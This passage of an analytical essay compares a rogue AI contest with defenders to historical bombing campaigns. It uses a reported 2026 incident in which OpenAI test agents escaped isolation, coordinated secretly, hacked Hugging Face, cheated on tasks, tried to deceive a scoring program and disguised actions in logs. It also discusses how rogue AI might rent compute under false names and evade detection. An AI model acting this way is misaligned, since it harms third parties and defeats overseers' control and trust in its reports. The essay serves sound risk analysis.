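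Other writers doubt the comparison or prefer a different one. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect rogue AI from public information, warns that the usual frameworks for analysing hostile groups assume human motives and working speeds. It still adapts one of them, but calls the result exploratory. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares an escaped AI to a rogue state such as North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. But a rogue AI would start without the territory and army that protect North Korea's hackers.

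The closest thing to a test case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of AI agents that it had tried to keep off the internet and apart from one another. The agents found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some of their tasks may have been impossible, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this appears to have motivated the cheating. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers, so they did not have to support themselves as a rogue population would. But they cooperated for days without permission, so the incident gives some evidence on questions we could otherwise only guess at.

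| Feature | Bombing campaigns | Which side gains with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse and invention | Reuse took weeks or months, invention usually a year or more | Attackers, most of all against neglected systems |
| Learning why an attack failed | Slow trial and error | Attackers, except where defenders hide how they detect attacks |
| Spreading a method | Uneven, from cell to cell | Attackers at first, defenders once they understand one copy |
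| Scarce experts | Losing one could hurt for years | Attackers |
| Safe areas and supply | Workshops and suppliers across a border | Defenders, while strong models need special hardware |
| Deploying a defence | 1.5 to 4 years for most vehicles in Iraq | Defenders, but only where one organisation controls the software |
| Stronger technology | Defenders had it throughout | Defenders, if they can trust their own models |

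### Old methods, new methods and failed attacks

A bombing group could revive only the old attack methods that its members remembered or could learn from others. Developers train AI models on much of what people have published about attacks on computers, so every copy starts with more old methods than any human group could remember. This helps attackers most where owners have left old flaws open. Elsewhere the two sides are more evenly matched, because defenders can use AI to work through the same methods before an attack.

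The pace of invention may change more with rogue AI. In the bombing contests, new types of trigger appeared years apart, and defenders sometimes had time to anticipate them. The models that broke into AISI's test network in 2026 did original security research in the process, and the median run took less than two days.

Attackers will also find it easier to learn why an attack failed. The IRA had to guess whether the Army had jammed a bomb or the bomb was faulty. A failed attack on software often produces an error message, and an attacker can install the same program privately and try again thousands of times.

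Even so, attackers can be badly wrong about defences they can't see. According to Greenblatt (2026), an outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident, the agents took only four hours to develop a cheat that worked for every task in the test. But they assumed that OpenAI's scoring program would check how they got their answers, and spent days looking for ways to deceive it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that OpenAI had probably never built that check, so the original cheat would have worked.

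Defenders can encourage such mistakes by keeping quiet about how they detect attacks, as the Pentagon did with its data on bombs. However, this secrecy can also prompt attacks on others. The agents' belief in a defence that did not exist delayed them, but it also led them to break into Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

The defenders' own evidence may become less reliable. IRA members worked hard to destroy evidence, and RAND describes a team washing down a pub with bleach after a murder in 2005. But the IRA could not rewrite the record of what the police had seen its members do. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained places where an agent had disguised its actions, all on a small scale. Investigators who rely on an AI's own logs need a second record that the AI cannot change.

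### Copies in place of cells and experts

More than 50 agents joined their main message board within a few hours of its first post and sent over a thousand messages. In about five days, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Bombing methods also spread among Iraqi cells, but there is no public evidence that they spread this fast.

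RAND warned in 2007 that a defence can lose its value almost at once if one group passes a workaround to another. It also found that some workarounds succeed only against certain opponents. The Tamil Tigers used satellite phones because they knew the Sri Lankan government could not monitor them, but doing the same against the Americans would have been dangerous. Organisations around the world run the same few operating systems, so a workaround used to attack software should succeed against more targets.

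Mistakes spread as well. The agent that had started the message board passed its false belief about the scoring program to a later agent, which then directed hundreds of others. Copies of the same model are also likely to share weaknesses, so a defence that catches one may catch most of them. That would make them more like the IRA, which had a central engineering department, than the separate cells in Iraq. Developers who understood one rogue copy might gain an advantage over the rest, as the British Army did from its lucky find in the 1980s.

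They would first have to recognise what they had found. OpenAI dealt with a break-in by its agents in early July, but the managers responsible did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating. The messages were available, much as Richard Clark Johnson's letters were, and reading them earlier might have prevented the attack.

A rogue AI clearly has an advantage over a bombing group in preserving its expertise. A bombing group could need years to replace an experienced engineer, but deleting one copy of an AI removes no skill from the others. *Signals in the Noise* adds that a rogue AI has no friends or associates for the police to trace. Investigators can trace the laboratory that built it, but that gets harder as the AI acquires its own computers.

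Attackers who can copy themselves can also run riskier experiments. METR found that some agents risked failing their own task to run tests whose results would help the group. IRA members took risks for their organisation too, but it lost a member's experience when he was caught and imprisoned.

### Computing power as a safe area

The IRA had workshops south of the border, and Shia militias in Iraq had suppliers in Iran. For a rogue AI, the nearest equivalent is computing power that nobody will cut off. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware than smaller ones. Relatively few organisations own such equipment, so defenders know where to look. They would lose some of this advantage if developers fitted the same abilities into smaller models, which could run unnoticed on ordinary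 machines.

*Signals in the Noise* describes a way round the problem: an AI agent could rent access to commercial models under a false name and get better results by having them do more computation on each task. It would need neither stolen weights nor its own chips, and the evidence would be in billing records and patterns of use. But it would depend on companies that could close its accounts, much as the militias depended on Iran for EFPs. This approach could work for an agent that nobody had noticed, but it would be poorly suited to a long fight against those companies.

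### Slow deployment and stronger models

Sending a software fix to millions of computers is much quicker than building thousands of jammers, so defenders ought to gain a great deal, but getting people to install the fix is difficult. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) points out that defenders, unlike attackers, have to keep their services running, follow regulations and control costs, and it argues that AI agents often widen this gap. American soldiers faced a similar problem when they had to choose between their jammers and their radios.

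A defence can also exist but not be in use. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack, but it ran the tests without them to measure what the models could do.

Partial deployment may even help attackers learn. Chassang argues that weak safeguards could train rogue agents, much as doses of antibiotic too weak to kill bacteria favour the resistant ones. In Iraq, attackers encountered each new jammer on a few vehicles before most patrols had it. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) offers a little evidence from AI, using a simple computer game between an attacker and four defenders. The attacker sheltered one unit behind another in 98 percent of games when the defenders also learned, but in only 21 percent when they moved at random.

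The attacker in this game therefore learned a lot from competent defenders and little from useless ones. If the same is true outside a toy game, the most dangerous defences are those good enough to force attackers to change but not good enough to stop them. Holding back a defence until everyone can have it avoids this problem, but it leaves people unprotected while they wait. In Iraq, patrols would have gone without jammers for two years or more. With software, the wait might be only a few days.

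Defenders in all three bombing campaigns had better scientists and far more money than the attackers, but still took longer to respond than the attackers did. Developers facing a rogue AI would probably have stronger models and more computing power than it would. Chassang suggests always holding some models back from wide release, as doctors keep some antibiotics in reserve, so that rogue agents cannot adapt to them in advance.

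The Hugging Face incident reveals a weakness in this plan. OpenAI had kept the model behind most of the attack for internal research, so the strongest model available was attacking rather than defending. British jammers in Northern Ireland posed no such risk because they could not act on their own. A reserve helps only if developers can trust it, and they may have less experience with an unreleased model than with any other.

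### When both sides speed up

The protected share is calculated as it was for the bombing contests, as A / (A + D), where A is the time attackers take to respond and D is the time defenders take to field a countermeasure. The figures below are invented, and the formula makes the same simplifications as it did for bombs.

| Case | A | D | Protected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 days | 180 days | 14% |
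| Both sides ten times faster | 3 days | 18 days | 14% |
| Only attackers ten times faster | 3 days | 180 days | Under 2% |
| Only defenders ten times faster | 30 days | 18 days | About 63% |
| Attackers ten times faster; defenders design faster but install at the old speed | 3 days | 153 days | About 2% |

AI changes the share only if it speeds up one side more than the other. In the last row, defenders originally spent 30 days designing a fix and 150 days installing it. If AI cuts the design time to 3 days but installation still takes 150, defenders are barely better off than if they had not used AI. This row is probably the most realistic for hospitals and local governments. A developer that can update all its own servers overnight is closer to the second row or even the fourth.

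The Hugging Face incident includes one real turn of the cycle. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found on 5 and 6 July. By 8 July the agents had a new way to exchange messages, and OpenAI began to contain them on 20 July. OpenAI was therefore protected for two days and unprotected for the next 12, so protection covered 14 percent of the period. This matches the figure in the first row only by coincidence. The share could be as low as 8 percent if protection is counted from 7 July, when the tests restarted. One turn in one company proves little, but it shows that a contest with AI agents can run on a scale of days.

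Shorter gaps could still help defenders if a rogue population needs time to grow. Suppose it doubles every 30 days while no defence is working. It then grows 64-fold in a 180-day gap, but only about 1.5-fold in an 18-day gap. Short gaps keep the population small if each new defence wipes out most of the copies, but if each defence only pauses growth, ten 18-day gaps allow as much growth as one 180-day gap. The example also assumes that money and chips limit growth; otherwise, an AI that thinks faster may multiply faster too.

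### Surviving and growing

The bombers kept finding ways round defences for years without approaching the technical level of the states they fought. The IRA's best triggers were adapted consumer products, and the most advanced bombs in Iraq depended on help from a state.

A rogue AI might survive in the same way and remain a nuisance. It would have to pay for or steal every server and keep moving to avoid discovery, and these precautions would slow it down as they did the IRA. Meanwhile, its former developers could buy chips openly and train better models. On this view, it would be a permanent problem for the police and security companies, like online fraud, but would never threaten to take over.

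According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, METR's researchers disagreed in their 2024 analysis of rogue replication about whether minimally capable rogue agents would reach a dangerous scale. That scale was defined as more than the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip. If a server with eight H100s rents for $16 an hour (an invented figure), that much computing power costs about $175 million a year. Few criminal groups could pay this, but it is far less than North Korea has stolen.

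The main objection to the nuisance view is that AI can do research on its own improvement. More money bought the IRA more weapons but did not make its engineers cleverer. A rogue AI with more computing power could run more copies, let each work longer on a problem, or train a better successor, and any of these could help it get more computing power. There is some evidence that running more copies helps, since METR found that the agents working together reached results that none could have reached alone.

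The developers can do the same thing with far more computing power. If a rogue AI starts with a hundredth of a developer's computing power and both amounts double every year, it still has a hundredth after ten years. To catch up, it would have to grow faster than the developer while hiding. That seems unlikely unless the developers slow down or the AI alone finds a way to use its chips much more efficiently.

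An AI that is behind the leading models can still be dangerous. If a certain level of skill is enough to cause a catastrophe whatever the defenders have, an AI two years behind would reach that level two years after the leading models do. If the defenders' stronger models can instead block each attack, the lag protects people for as long as it lasts. The bombing record has examples of both. Jammers made whole families of radio triggers nearly useless, but bombs made with fertiliser and pressure plates kept killing soldiers of the best-equipped army in the world. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that it may be impossible to regain control once even one powerful AI is released. That is much more plausible if some attacks have no good defence than if better models can stop them all.

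A difference in motive favours the defenders. The bombers wanted to fight, but a model that can replicate itself may never try to replicate. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites AISI's finding that models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, though no model tried to do so spontaneously in its tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and Chassang notes that the reports do not suggest they made full copies of themselves. Those agents still did considerable harm, but agents that are not trying to survive should be easier to shut down than the IRA was.

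### What happens when both sides invest more?

If AI makes everyone better at finding flaws in software, the effect may change direction over time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model a system with N hidden flaws. Attackers find x of them at random, and defenders find and fix y of them at random. On average, the number left for attackers to use is

x(N − y) / N

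If there are ten flaws and both sides put equal effort into finding them, attackers end up with an average of 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 1.6 when each finds eight, and none when both find all ten. More effort on both sides helps attackers at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but helps defenders later, when they have found nearly all of them.

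Defence can win in the end only if a full defence at any one point stops the attack there and defenders have the resources to defend every point fully. Neither condition held on the roads of Iraq, where a vehicle with a working jammer could still be hit by a bomb set off by wire. Software is more promising, because a program has a limited number of flaws and a proper fix lasts. For software, the model would therefore predict a bad period for defenders followed by a better one.

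The important question is how long the bad period lasts, and the model can't be used to predict that. It treats a flaw as closed once defenders find it, but many owners install fixes late. Programmers also keep adding new flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defence wins decisively only if defenders can close flaws faster than programmers add them. More encouragingly, they find that defenders gain if both sides tend to discover the same flaws, which seems likely when both use similar AI models.

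Their model also has only one round. They suspect that more rounds would not change the basic pattern, but they did not study this in depth. This limitation matters because bombers who met a strong defence often switched to another kind of attack, and an AI that ran out of software flaws to exploit could try to deceive employees instead.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) argues that new technology has seldom shifted the balance between offense and defense much. Part of the evidence is a graph of deaths in conflict that shows no long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, calls the stability interesting but objects that deaths do not measure the balance. This is a good objection, and it also applies to the study of fatal days in Iraq and Afghanistan.

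### Campaigns that ended early

The IRA, the Iraqi insurgents and the Taliban are famous partly because they lasted, and the groups that lasted are the ones that adapted. Suppose 100 groups start bombing, each meets one new defence a year, and each has a 70 percent chance of getting round it and otherwise collapses. After ten years about three groups are left. Each has beaten all ten defences it met, so a historian who studied only those three would conclude that attackers always get round new defences, although the true rate was 70 percent.

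Groups that failed to adapt are hard to find in the literature. RAND gives one example, from 2005 interviews with police experts in Northern Ireland. The Real IRA and the Continuity IRA, splinter groups that drew some of their members from the Provisional IRA, had trouble adopting its more advanced weapons. Some such groups were going back to simpler methods because they could not make the complicated ones work. So even groups that inherited people and designs directly did not always have the skill to use those designs. Copies of an AI would not have this problem, since each would have all the skills of the original.

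The failures of small groups are also less reassuring when the attacker can copy itself. If only three of 100 AIs survived, they could replace the other 97 if they found enough computing power, which three surviving bombing groups could not do. The replacements would all be copies of AIs that had got past the defences. The average success rate is therefore a less useful measure of the danger from rogue AI than of the danger from bombers, and the chance that at least one copy survives matters more.

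The public evidence on AI also has gaps. People know about the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI and Hugging Face noticed and disclosed it. The record would not include a population of rogue AIs that hid successfully, or an escape that a developer stopped early and never announced.
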